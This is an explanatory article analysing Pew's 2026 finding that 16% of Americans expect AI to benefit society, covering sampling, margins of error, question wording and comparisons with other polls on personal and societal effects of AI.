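# The 2026 Pew poll in which 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on society

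## The survey behind the 16% figure

On 17 June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, reported that 16% of US adults expect artificial intelligence (AI) to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expect a negative one. Both figures come from a survey of 5,119 adults, described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In the same survey, 49% said they use chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini.

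The 16% is a sum of two answers. Pew asked people whether they thought "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years" would be positive or negative, and offered five grades plus a "not sure". Pew Research Center (2026) published the full distribution:

| Answer | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- |
| Very positive | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 12% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% |
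| Somewhat negative | 20% |
| Very negative | 20% |
| Not sure | 13% |

The top two rows add up to the positive share, and the two negative rows add up to the negative share. Another 44% gave the mixed answer or were not sure, so the 84% outside the positive share are not all pessimists. The strong answers are more lopsided than the headline numbers, with "very negative" outnumbering "very positive" five to one.

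According to the questionnaire released by Pew Research Center (2026), some respondents got the five grades in order from very positive to very negative and others got them in reverse, since people in a hurry tend to pick whatever is near the top. "Not sure" always came last, and telephone interviewers read it aloud like any other option. The question came fourth in the published questionnaire, after items on how much people had heard about AI, what kind of AI first comes to mind, and how often they interact with it. Pew didn't define AI, so each person answered about whatever they took it to be. Pew's earlier surveys had opened the "how much have you heard" item with a one-sentence definition.

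### How Pew finds and interviews people

All 5,119 respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly. Nobody can volunteer for it. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, recruitment starts each year with a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's master list of residential addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew mails each household a letter and a small incentive. To keep the choice of person random too, the adult with the next birthday fills in a recruitment survey, which ends with an invitation to join the panel. Pew recruited members who joined before 2018 by random telephone dialling instead.

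For the February 2026 survey, Pew selected 5,854 panel members. It included every non-Hispanic Asian member, to get enough interviews to report results for that small group separately, and sampled everyone else at rates meant to mirror the adult population. The polling firm SSRS conducted the interviews in English and Spanish, 4,930 of them online and 189 by telephone with a live interviewer. Respondents received $5 to $15, depending on how hard their part of the population is to reach. The few telephone interviews keep people who don't use the internet in the sample, and leaving them out would be an obvious gap in a poll about AI.

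Next comes weighting, which makes some people's answers count for more and other people's for less until the sample resembles the country. Asian adults gave 554 of the 5,119 interviews, about 11%, which is more than their share of the population, so Pew scales their answers down. The process has two rounds. Each panel member starts with a weight that reflects the chance of recruitment, and Pew adjusts it for the people who ignored the invitation or left the panel. After the interviews Pew adjusts again, so that the respondents match outside figures:

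- age, gender, education, race and region, from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey
- volunteering, from a federal survey on civic life
- internet use, religion and party, from Pew's own reference survey of 2025
- turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election, with the vote shares taken from official results

Finally Pew trims the most extreme weights, so that a handful of unusual respondents cannot swing a result.

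Pew could not weight the sample by attitudes to AI because there is no official count of how many people hold each view. If people who dislike AI are more willing to take surveys than people of the same age, education, party and internet habits who like it, the weighting would not correct the imbalance.

### An 87% response rate and a 3% one

Of the 5,854 people Pew selected from its panel in February, 5,119 (87%) completed the survey. Most of the others, 584 people, never logged on or picked up the phone, and Pew discarded seven interviews for careless answering. Gottfried and colleagues also report a cumulative response rate of 3%, which is lower because it also accounts for people who didn't respond to the original letters inviting them to join the panel.

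For every 1,000 people Pew tried to recruit, about 120 (12%) answered the recruitment survey, and about 89 of those (74%) agreed to join the panel. By February 2026, only about 36 of the joiners (40%) were still active. Some had quit, and Pew occasionally retires members from overrepresented groups. Of those 36, about 31 (87%) answered the poll.

How much damage can this do? For a simple percentage, the error from missing people is

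error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' figure − nonrespondents' figure)

At a 3% response rate the first factor is 0.97, so nearly all of the difference between respondents and nonrespondents ends up in the result. If 20% of the missing 97% would have expected a positive impact, even after weighting, the true figure would be 19.9% and Pew's 16% would be almost four points too low. With a 60% response rate, the same difference would make the result only 1.6 points too low. If the two groups don't differ, a 3% rate introduces no error. A low response rate therefore makes a large error possible, but only other evidence can show whether one occurred.

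Polls with low response rates have been more accurate than the 3% might suggest. *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*, by Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, compared Pew's telephone polls, then at a response rate of about 9%, with government-funded surveys that most people answer. Party identification differed by less than two points on average. Pew's polls overstated voter registration by about as much in 2014 as they had in 1996, when 37% of people responded. But 46% of the telephone sample said they had worked with neighbours on a local problem, compared with 8% in the government's survey. Agreeing to a survey is a mildly public-spirited act, and people who do it also tend to be more active in their communities. These were telephone polls from a decade ago, so the findings apply only loosely to a web panel.

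Politically engaged people may also hold stronger opinions. *Survey Nonresponse and Mass Polarization*, an analysis of Pew data, links falling response rates to samples with too many engaged respondents, whose views on several domestic issues are more polarized than other people's. Mellon and Prosser (2021) replied that the effect depends on why people are missing from the sample, since call screening that has little to do with politics causes less bias than refusals by people who find politics boring. If the polarization finding extends to AI, Pew's panel has somewhat too many people who choose the "very" answers and too few in the middle, but that alone doesn't show whether the 16% is too high or too low.

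If Pew's panel attracts people who are well informed about AI, a rough check suggests that the poll makes Americans look only slightly more hopeful than they are. In Pew's breakdown, 20% of adults who had heard a lot about AI expected a positive impact, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. The first group makes up 48% of the weighted sample. If its real share were only 38%, and the other ten points belonged to people who had heard a little, the share of adults expecting a positive impact would fall from about 16% to a little over 15%.

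Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports the most direct test of the panel, from 2021. Nearly 30,000 adults in six samples answered the same questionnaire. Three samples came from randomly recruited panels, including the American Trends Panel, and three from "opt-in" sources, where people sign themselves up. The study compared their answers with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data, on matters such as health, work and voting. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. However, all three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points. Pew now weights on turnout directly, which corrects that number but doesn't prove that voters on the panel think like other voters. The benchmarks are also facts about people's lives, and a forecast about AI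 can't be checked that way. Two or three points is still the best available guess for the error in the 16% figure, apart from any caused by the question's wording.

AI-generated answers are a serious concern in opt-in polls. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested a sample of 11,114 people, 10% of whom claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Mercer considers randomly recruited panels generally immune to such respondents. Courtney Kennedy, who heads Pew's methods work, explained in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* in May 2026 that cheating on these panels pays little. Members have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11, so a cheat would make about $22 a month. Kennedy concedes that a member could still give the questions to a chatbot. Bogus respondents tend to answer "yes" and "approve", so an opt-in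 poll would, if anything, probably overstate support for AI.

### The margin of error at 16%

Even a perfectly run sample differs from the whole population by luck. The margin of error puts a size on that luck: if Pew repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within the margin of the true value. For a share p in a sample of n people,

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p × (1 − p) / n)

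Here d is the design effect, the loss of precision that comes with weighting. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* treats it as an essential part of an honest margin. For a 50% result among 5,119 people, the formula gives 1.4 points with no design effect. Pew reports 1.6, so d must be around 1.36, which makes the weighted survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,750 people.

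That margin of ±1.6 points applies to a result of 50%, where the margin is widest. Pollsters customarily quote the widest value, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's guide *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). The margin is proportional to the square root of p × (1 − p), where p is the share giving an answer. This is 0.5 at 50% and 0.367 at 16%, so the margin for the 16% result is about ±1.2 points. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure could be roughly 15% to 17%. For the gap between two answers to the same question, Pew's rule of thumb is to double the published margin, which gives about 3 points. The positive and negative shares are 24 points apart, well beyond that margin.

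Subgroups have fewer respondents, so their margins of error are wider. The last column below shows Pew's published margin for each group, scaled in the same way to the group's positive share.

| Group | Interviews | Published margin | Positive share | Margin at that share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 5,119 | ±1.6 | 16% | ±1.2 |
| Ages 18–29 | 723 | ±4.3 | 14% | ±3.0 |
| Ages 30–49 | 1,774 | ±2.6 | 17% | ±2.0 |
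| Ages 50–64 | 1,323 | ±2.9 | 18% | ±2.2 |
| Ages 65 and over | 1,290 | ±3.0 | 15% | ±2.1 |
| Asian adults (English speakers) | 554 | ±5.6 | 30% | ±5.1 |

The largest difference in positive share between age groups is four points, from 14% to 18%, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Because the percentages are rounded, the actual difference could fall within that margin, so the results don't support ranking the generations by optimism. The figure for Asian adults differs clearly from the national one, despite its wide margin of error.

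All of this concerns only sampling luck. AAPOR warns that no one can compute an overall margin that includes problems such as badly worded questions and poor interviewing, and it concedes in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* that the margins pollsters report are usually too small. G. Elliott Morris reports in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* that about 23% of 10,443 election polls from 1998 to 2025 missed the result by more than their theoretical margin. Luck alone would account for 5%. Morris suggests roughly doubling the reported margin, which here gives a range of about 14% to 18%. That range is probably wider than it needs to be, because election pollsters also have to guess who will vote and Morris's formula omits the design effect that Pew includes. The range doesn't account for how a different question would have changed the answers.

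### February answers, June headlines

Pew surveyed respondents between 17 and 23 February 2026, almost four months before publishing the results in June, so nothing that happened in AI that spring can have affected their answers. The 16% figure does not come from the survey of 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of ±1.8, whose methodology Pew Research Center (2026) published in July.

Pew contrasted rising chatbot use with negative expectations of AI in its summary, and press coverage picked up the contrast. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Americans are adopting AI tools faster than they are gaining confidence in the institutions meant to govern them, and that the gap between use and trust is widening. It also said that some of the attitude figures came from earlier polling. Pew did print older results next to the new ones for several questions, including those on confidence in government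 and companies, but for the question on society's next 20 years it printed only results from February 2026.

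## What it means to expect a positive impact

The people in the 16% expect AI to do society more good than harm over the next 20 years. Pew didn't put it in those words, but it offered "equally positive and negative" as a separate answer, so respondents who chose "somewhat positive" or "very positive" presumably expected the benefits to be larger. The 16% leaves out everyone who expects real benefits but equal or greater harms.

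Many people expect AI to help in a particular field but don't expect its overall impact to be positive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,330 adults conducted in February and March 2026 with almost the same answer scale as Pew's. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next ten years, while 57% expected a positive impact on medical research and discoveries. So at least 40% of adults expected AI to help medical research but didn't expect a positive impact on the country overall.

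### One set of answers, several headlines

Gizmodo reported in its headline that just 16% of Americans believe AI will positively impact society. The same answers support other headlines, and the arithmetic behind each of them is correct:

| Possible headline | Calculation |
| --- | --- |
| 16% expect more good than harm | 4 + 12 |
| 40% expect more harm than good | 20 + 20 |
| 47% expect at least as much good as harm | 4 + 12 + 31 |
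| 71% expect at least as much harm as good | 31 + 20 + 20 |
| Of those who took a side, 29% were positive | 16 / (16 + 40) |

The 47% and the 71% add up to more than 100% because both include the 31% who gave the mixed answer. An AI company would prefer to cite the 47%, and a campaigner against AI would prefer the 71%. Both figures are misleading without an explanation, since people who gave the mixed answer make up about two-thirds of the 47% and more than two-fifths of the 71%.

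The 29% describes the public poorly because it leaves out the 44% who gave the mixed answer or were not sure. It is useful for comparing polls, though, because pollsters offer different middle answers, which attract different numbers of people. A share calculated only among those who took a side depends less on how many people chose the middle answer.

One can also score the grades from +2 for "very positive" to −2 for "very negative" and average them. Leaving out the people who weren't sure, the average is about −0.46, roughly halfway between the mixed answer and "somewhat negative". But this assumes that the step from "somewhat" to "very" is as large as the step from mixed to "somewhat", and there is no particular reason to believe that. The least misleading short summary is probably the 16% and the 40% together, with the 31% as well if there is room.

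### Three hard cases

People who agree completely about what AI will do could still give different answers to Pew's question. Suppose three people all expect AI to cure several major diseases and put millions of people out of work. Pew's scale doesn't define how to weigh one effect against the other, so the person who cares most about the diseases would tick "somewhat positive", the person who cares most about the jobs would tick "somewhat negative", and the person who finds the two hard to compare would probably give the mixed answer.

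This combination of views is fairly common. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025) reports that in the August 2024 survey, 44% of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years, and 64% expected it to lead to fewer jobs. These figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% expected both. If the two beliefs were independent, the overlap would be about 28%. The 2026 Annenberg surveys covered 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected a positive impact than a negative one. For employment and jobs, 12% expected a positive impact and 58% a negative one. Someone who judged AI's overall impact by counting the positive and negative areas would therefore tend to expect a negative one, even with very high hopes for medicine.

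Now take someone who thinks AI will very likely bring large benefits but has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Pew asked what the impact "will be", which sounds like a request for the most likely outcome, and on that reading the answer is "very positive". Someone who thinks in averages could reach the opposite answer. If the benefit is worth B, the catastrophe costs C and its probability is p, then

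average outcome = (1 − p) × B − p × C

With a 5% chance of catastrophe, the average turns negative once the catastrophe is more than 19 times as bad as the benefit is good. Human extinction would easily pass that threshold, so a person who has it in mind might tick "very negative" while believing that things will most likely go well. Others with the same beliefs might give the mixed answer, or say they aren't sure, since they don't know which of the two futures will happen. None of these answers shows how likely the respondent thinks each outcome is. Even "somewhat positive" is ambiguous, because it can mean a modest benefit or a large one that the respondent isn't confident about.

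Few people rule out serious harm from AI. In August 2024, only 3% thought it not at all likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, while 35% thought it extremely or very likely and 32% somewhat likely. The question didn't define major harm, so respondents could have meant anything from large-scale fraud to a catastrophe.

The third case is someone who expects AI to change very little. Pew offered no answer choice for this view. "Equally positive and negative" is technically right if both effects are close to zero, but it suggests large effects that cancel out. "Not sure" is also wrong, because the person may be confident that AI will change little.

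Some pollsters do offer an answer for people who expect little change. YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April about AI's effects on society, and 17% chose the middle answer, "neither positive nor negative". Only 5% said AI would affect society "a little" or "not at all", so people who expected little change can account for at most 5 of those 17 points. The rest probably chose "neither" because they expected positive and negative effects to balance out. Leaving out this option therefore makes little difference to Pew's question about society. It could matter more for the question about personal impact, since 28% told YouGov that AI would affect their own life only a little or not at all.

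### Mixed answers and unsure ones

It is tempting to add the 31% who gave Pew the mixed answer to the 13% who were not sure and call all of them undecided. The Annenberg data suggest that this would be a mistake. In the February–March survey, the two answers went in opposite directions as people's use of AI increased:

| Use of AI in the past month | Mixed answer | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 20% | 23% |
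| From once or twice to a few times | 31% | 8% |
| Many times or almost every day | 38% | 5% |

People with the least experience of AI are the least likely to give the mixed answer, while "not sure" becomes less common with experience. This suggests that the mixed answer isn't mostly a polite way of saying "I don't know". The group that never used AI had only 195 people, so its figures could be off by several points, but the survey in June and July had much the same pattern. Many people who choose the mixed answer have probably thought about AI and see both sides. Others may choose it to avoid thinking about the question further, and these figures don't show how many people are in each group.

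Some people give no opinion even when a poll offers only two opposing answers. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), live telephone interviewers asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The question offered no middle answer or "not sure", but 11% still gave no opinion. That share was 17% among those who said they knew hardly anything about AI and 5% among those who said they knew a great deal. In Pew's February 2026 survey, which offered "not sure", fewer than 0.5% skipped the society question, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). The explicit option therefore seems to let people without a view say so instead of guessing or leaving the question blank.

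Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both of its surveys, about four months apart. Among the 1,089 included in the calculation, the correlation between their two answers on AI's national impact was a moderate 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second. Quite a few people changed their answer, even though the total expecting a negative impact only went from 42% to 39%, a difference that chance could explain. If Pew repeated its poll a few months later, some of the 16% would probably switch to "equally positive and negative", and other people would switch to expecting a positive impact.

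### Two ways to ask about personal impact

Pew has used two different sets of answer options when asking Americans how AI will affect them personally. In August 2024, people could say that AI was more likely to benefit them, that it was more likely to harm them, or that they were not sure. In February 2026, Pew offered the same options as in its question about society, including the mixed answer.

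| Answer | August 2024 | February 2026 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit / positive | 24% | 23% | −1 |
| Harm / negative | 43% | 31% | −12 |
| Mixed answer | not offered | 27% | +27 |
| Not sure | 33% | 19% | −14 |

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that the public was far more likely to expect harm than benefit from AI in 2024. The gap narrowed from 19 points that year to 8 in 2026, and a careless reader could conclude that Americans had become much less afraid of AI.

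The more likely explanation is that people moved to the mixed answer when it was offered. Its 27 points equal the losses from the other answers: 12 from the negative side, 14 from "not sure" and 1 from the positive side. If so, many people who see both good and bad in AI say "harm" or "not sure" when they have to choose, and hardly any say "benefit". A real decline in fear is also hard to believe because the negative share rose from about 34% to 40% on the 20-year question about the country or society, whose wording hardly changed between the two surveys.

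This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the mixed answer. The surveys were 18 months apart, and over that time the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 40% to 48%, which could by itself have made fewer people unsure. Pew also changed the question. In 2024 it was about "the increased use" of AI and had no time limit, while in 2026 it was about AI's impact over 20 years and came straight after the question about society. And "more likely to benefit you than harm you" is partly a question about probability. Someone who expects large benefits and a small chance of catastrophe can answer it easily, but would find it much harder to choose between "positive" and "negative". To isolate the effect of the mixed answer, Pew would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

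### Why other polls give 9% or 34%

Other pollsters asked similar questions in 2025 and 2026, and their positive shares range from 9% to 34%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the lowest share, with 9% believing AI does more good than harm in a survey of 3,270 adults conducted with Bentley University. Quinnipiac's 34% is the highest. Three YouGov polls fall in between, one for *The Economist* (2026) and two of the firm's own, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

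The last column of the table gives the positive share among those who took a side. Words in quotation marks are the pollster's own.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Middle answer | Result | Positive among side-takers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 Feb 2026 | 5,119 adults | Impact of AI "on society over the next 20 years" | "Equally positive and negative" | 16% positive, 31% middle, 40% negative, 13% not sure | 29% |
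| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 Feb–20 Mar 2026 | 1,330 adults | Impact of AI "on the U.S." over the next 10 years | Equal | 17% positive, 32% middle, 42% negative, 9% not sure | 29% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 Jun–19 Jul 2026 | 1,320 adults | Same | Equal | 18% positive, 35% middle, 39% negative, 8% not sure | 32% |
| YouGov for *The Economist*, 6–9 Mar 2026 | 1,563 citizens | Effects of AI on society, from entirely positive to entirely negative | Equally positive and negative | 16% positive, 27% middle, 47% negative | 25% |
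| Gallup with Bentley University, 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more good than harm or more harm than good | Equal amounts of both | 9% good, 52% middle, 39% harm | 19% |
| YouGov, 14–16 Aug 2025 | 1,128 citizens | Whether "the benefits of AI for society" outweigh the drawbacks, greatly or somewhat | "About equal" | 25% benefits, 20% middle, 36% drawbacks, 19% don't know | 41% |
| YouGov, 8–10 Jan 2026 | 1,133 citizens | "The effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society will be...?" | "Neither positive nor negative" | 26% positive, 18% middle, 49% negative, 6% not sure | 35% |
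| YouGov, 31 Mar–2 Apr 2026 | 1,099 citizens | Same | "Neither positive nor negative" | 31% positive, 17% middle, 46% negative, 8% not sure | 40% |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 Mar 2026 | 1,397 adults | On "your day-to-day life", will AI "do more good than harm or do more harm than good?" | None | 34% good, 55% harm, 11% no opinion | 38% |

Polls by Pew, Annenberg and YouGov (for *The Economist*) found similar positive shares, from 16% to 18%, and all three offered a middle answer in which good and bad are equal. Pew and Annenberg recruit their panels at random, while YouGov's members sign themselves up, so a shared recruitment method can't explain the agreement. The time horizon doesn't seem to matter much, since Annenberg asked about the next 10 years and Pew about the next 20.

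The most useful comparison is between the two YouGov polls from March and April, which asked about the effects on society within four weeks of each other. The share of respondents who gave a positive answer was 16% when the middle option was "equally positive and negative" and 31% when it was "neither positive nor negative". Chance could account for a difference of four or five points between samples of this size, but hardly for 15. The negative share was 47% in the first poll and 46% in the second.

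YouGov changed the other answers too, but the middle answer is probably the main cause of the 31%. "Neither" suggests that nothing much will happen, so a person who expects plenty of good and plenty of bad has to lean one way or the other unless "equally" is offered. The milder favourable answer was "somewhat positive" in April, but "more positive than negative" on the matching question about the economy in the *Economist* poll, which YouGov (2026) published in full. People could take "somewhat positive" to mean that AI will have some good effects, which is easier to agree with. But Pew and Annenberg also used "somewhat positive" and got 16% to 18%, so that wording can't be enough to produce 31%.

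It's less clear why the "equally" answer should draw so many people from the positive side and none from the negative side. One possible reason is that pessimists hold their view more strongly. In YouGov's April poll, about half of the negative answers were "very negative", while only about a quarter of the positive ones were "very positive". That can't fully explain it, because the milder answers were about equally common on both sides, at 23% and 22%, and the mildly negative people apparently didn't switch to "equally". On Pew's personal question, the new mixed answer seems to have drawn people from the negative side instead. Offering a mixed answer clearly changes the result, but which side it draws people from seems to depend on the other answers offered.

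YouGov's August 2025 poll fits the pattern less neatly, because it offered "about equal" as an answer and still found 25% on the positive side. It was taken six months before the others, and opinion may have changed in that time. The wording may also have raised the figure, since people weighed benefits against "drawbacks", a milder word than "harm".

Gallup and Pew found almost the same negative shares, 39% and 40%, but Gallup's positive share was 9% compared with Pew's 16%. Gallup reported three answers and Pew five, so Gallup had no "somewhat" for people who lean only slightly towards AI, and 52% ended up in the middle. Gallup's statement is also about what AI does now. Someone who expects great benefits from AI in the 2040s but sees little so far could truthfully give Gallup the middle answer and Pew a positive one. But YouGov (2026) found in a February survey that 29% thought AI had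 already had a positive effect on society and 43% a negative one, close to the shares who expected such effects in its January and April surveys.

Quinnipiac's question produced both the highest positive share and the highest negative share, as expected when people have no middle answer. It also asked about people's own day-to-day lives, a detail that is often left out when the result is reported. The headline of Ticong (2026), *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, omits it, which makes the 55% who expected more harm seem to be judging AI in general. On health care, Quinnipiac's respondents split almost evenly, with 43% expecting more good and 45% more harm. On education, 27% expected more good and 64% more harm.

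In every row of the table, the negative share is larger than the positive one, and the positive share among those who took a side is between 19% and 41%. A differently worded question can still produce an even split. According to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), Gallup offered people two opposing statements in 2025, and each got 49%. One described AI as "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use for good. The other called it very different from earlier technology and a threat to humans and society. Each statement combines a claim about how new AI is with a claim about whether it will do harm, so neither fits a person who considers AI entirely new and mostly beneficial. The hopeful statement is also easy to agree with. Someone who expects a rough 20 years, and would answer "somewhat negative"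 to Pew, can still believe that people will eventually learn to use AI well.

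## Effects on society and effects on oneself

Americans are less gloomy about what AI will do to them than about what it will do to society. The full answers published by Pew Research Center show where the two forecasts differ:

| Answer | Society | Oneself | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very positive | 4% | 6% | +2 |
| Somewhat positive | 12% | 17% | +5 |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 27% | −4 |
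| Somewhat negative | 20% | 19% | −1 |
| Very negative | 20% | 12% | −8 |
| Not sure | 13% | 19% | +6 |

The share of Americans expecting a positive effect from AI was seven points higher for themselves than for society. The share expecting a negative effect was nine points lower, and nearly all of that difference came from "very negative" answers. Because the same people answered both questions, chance could account for at most about two of the seven points and three of the nine.

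These totals don't show how each person combined the two answers, but subtracting them gives minimums. At least 9% of adults expected a negative impact on society but not on themselves, and at least 7% expected a positive impact on themselves but not on society. The real figures are probably higher, since some people will have given the opposite combination, which shrinks the difference between the totals.

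Some people may have given milder answers about themselves because they expect AI to have little effect on them, a view that 28% expressed in YouGov's spring poll. In Pew's poll, 59% of respondents were working for pay and 22% had retired. A retired person can expect AI to eliminate many jobs and still see no direct threat to their own income.

### How both forecasts can be right

Suppose an accounting firm has 20 bookkeepers who each work 40 hours a week, and a chatbot saves each of them two of those hours. That saving is fairly ordinary, since in the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 31% of workers who had recently used AI at work said it saved them one to two hours, and another quarter said it saved less than one. Together the bookkeepers save 40 hours a week, which is one full-time job. The firm doesn't dismiss anyone, but when a bookkeeper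 retires, it leaves the post empty because 19 people can now do the work of 20.

Each remaining bookkeeper completes about 5% more work with less drudgery, which may help when asking for a raise. The person who would have got the twentieth job loses out, and may never find out that it would have existed. A bookkeeper who expects other firms to do the same could answer "somewhat positive" for herself and "somewhat negative" for society without contradicting herself.

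The example depends on the firm having a fixed amount of work. If it uses the spare hours to take on more clients, it may hire a replacement after all, and nobody loses. The bookkeeper's gain is also insecure, because over 20 years she may well need a new job, and her trade would then have fewer openings.

So far, AI has saved only a small share of work time across the economy. Generative AI was saving 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, based on workers' own estimates, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. If employers turned all those hours into job cuts, about one job in 45 would go. Most workers could then correctly expect both that they would keep their jobs and that the country would have fewer jobs.

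A harm that falls heavily on a few people produces this pattern even without a chain of cause and effect like the one at the accounting firm. Suppose AI gives everyone a benefit worth b, and costs a share q of the population an amount H each. Then

average effect per person = b − q × H

With b = 1, q = 10% and H = 20, the average effect is −1, although 90% of people are better off. If everyone could foresee these outcomes, 90% would tell Pew that AI's impact on them would be positive, and everyone who judged society by the average would call its impact on society negative. But people don't know in advance whether they will be among the 10% who end up worse off, so only those who answer with their most likely outcome would still say "positive" for themselves.

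Workers seem to separate their own jobs from jobs in general. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* reports that in an October 2025 survey, 20% of workers worried that generative AI would replace their job, and 20% thought that having it available would improve their career. Among those who had used it at work in the past month, 81% agreed that it saved them time. By contrast, 71% of adults in Pew's June 2026 survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States. The 51-point difference between that share and the share of workers worried about being replaced overstates how far apart the two views are, since losing one's own job is more drastic than a fall in the national total, and the Federal Reserve asked about worry without Pew's 20-year timeframe.

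### What users say chatbots do for them

Pew also asked the 2,605 respondents who use chatbots whether chatbots help or hurt them in five areas. Gottfried and colleagues reported the results as shares of all adults. These are about half the shares among chatbot users, because roughly half of adults don't use chatbots and weren't asked.

| Area | Helps (users) | Neither (users) | Hurts (users) | Helps (all adults) | Hurts (all adults) |
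| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity | 61% | 29% | 9% | 30% | 5% |
| How informed they are | 58% | 32% | 10% | 28% | 5% |
| Creativity | 43% | 35% | 22% | 21% | 11% |
| Happiness | 16% | 74% | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| Relationships | 13% | 72% | 15% | 6% | 7% |

Among people who use chatbots, those who report a productivity gain outnumber those who report a loss by nearly seven to one. The 30% for productivity doesn't mean that the other 70% of Americans find chatbots useless at work.

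Users mostly reported modest, practical benefits. Sixty-one percent said chatbots help their productivity, including 40% who said they help a little. Nearly three-quarters reported no effect on their happiness or their relationships. Slightly more said chatbots hurt their relationships than said they help, but the difference could be due to chance. Of the five areas, users were most divided on creativity, with more than a fifth saying chatbots make them less creative. Among users, 36% enjoy using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, and 25% enjoy it not too much or not at all.

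People who tried a chatbot and got nothing out of it have probably stopped using it and would not be counted as users, so the 61% is probably higher than the share of non-users who would benefit if they started. Pew also recorded people's impressions of their own productivity and didn't measure their output.

Even if people are right that chatbots make them a little more productive, it doesn't follow that AI will improve their lives over 20 years. At least 7% of adults say chatbots already make them more productive but don't expect AI's overall impact on them to be positive. They may be weighing the time saved against a threat to their job, or they may think an hour a week is too little to matter.

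### What people expect for everyone

In the June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the U.S. over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Another 5% expected more jobs, and 10% expected not much difference (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Many people who expect fewer jobs overall can still think their own occupation is fairly safe. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* reports that in the August 2024 survey, 73% of all adults expected fewer jobs for cashiers, 59% for journalists, 43% for teachers, 33% for truck drivers and 23% for lawyers.

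Pew also asked in 2024 about AI's impact on ten fields of American life. The largest share, 44%, expected a positive impact on medical care, followed by 24% for schools, 23% for how people do their jobs, 21% for the economy, and 20% for arts and entertainment. Only 10% expected a positive impact on the news people get and 9% on elections, while about half expected a negative impact on each.

The top and bottom of that list fit the idea that people see AI's benefits as private and its harms as shared. Patients can imagine AI improving their own diagnosis, but an election's result affects everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. The middle of the list fits less well, because education also benefits people individually, yet hopes for schools were not much higher than for the economy. Many people were unsure, including 28% about AI's effect on criminal justice and 23% about its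 effect on elections.

Answers about creativity can be compared more directly. Pew Research Center reported that in June 2025 about half of Americans thought AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, and about half said the same of people's ability to form meaningful relationships. Far fewer expected improvement in either. Yet chatbot users in February 2026 were about twice as likely to say that chatbots help their own creativity as that they hurt it, and most saw no effect on their relationships.

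The two surveys can't establish that people think AI makes others duller and lonelier while leaving themselves unharmed. About half of adults don't use chatbots, and they could in principle make up the entire half who expected creativity to suffer. The 2025 question was also about the future effects of AI in general, while the 2026 question was about the current effects of chatbots. A user might find chatbots a helpful source of ideas today and still worry about children who grow up with them.

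Productivity shows a similar contrast. In August 2024, only 17% of adults thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make humans more productive over 20 years. In February 2026, 30% of all adults said chatbots already made them more productive, though most of them said only a little. The difference is partly because many people started using chatbots in the 18 months in between, and partly because the 17% excludes people who answered "somewhat likely".

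### Data security and the pace of AI

In the February 2026 survey, 71% thought the increased use of AI would make "your personal information" less secure. Only 3% thought it would become more secure, and 10% expected little difference. The wording makes this a forecast about oneself, though the figure often appears in lists of what Americans fear for society. A data breach can affect both society and individuals, since one careless company can expose millions of people, who must each deal with the consequences.

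The answers on data security complicate the division into private benefits and collective harms. At least 40% of adults expected their own information to become less secure but did not expect AI's overall impact on them to be negative. Perhaps they think their data is already all over the internet, or they accept the risk in exchange for something useful. But among adults who don't use chatbots, 54% said concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason.

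In the poll, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. At least 23% of adults therefore thought AI was moving too fast but did not expect its overall impact on society to be negative. Someone can reasonably look forward to what AI will do for medicine and still want schools and employers to have more time to adjust. The 63% is the share of Americans who want a slower pace, not the share who oppose AI.

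### Gloom about the country in general

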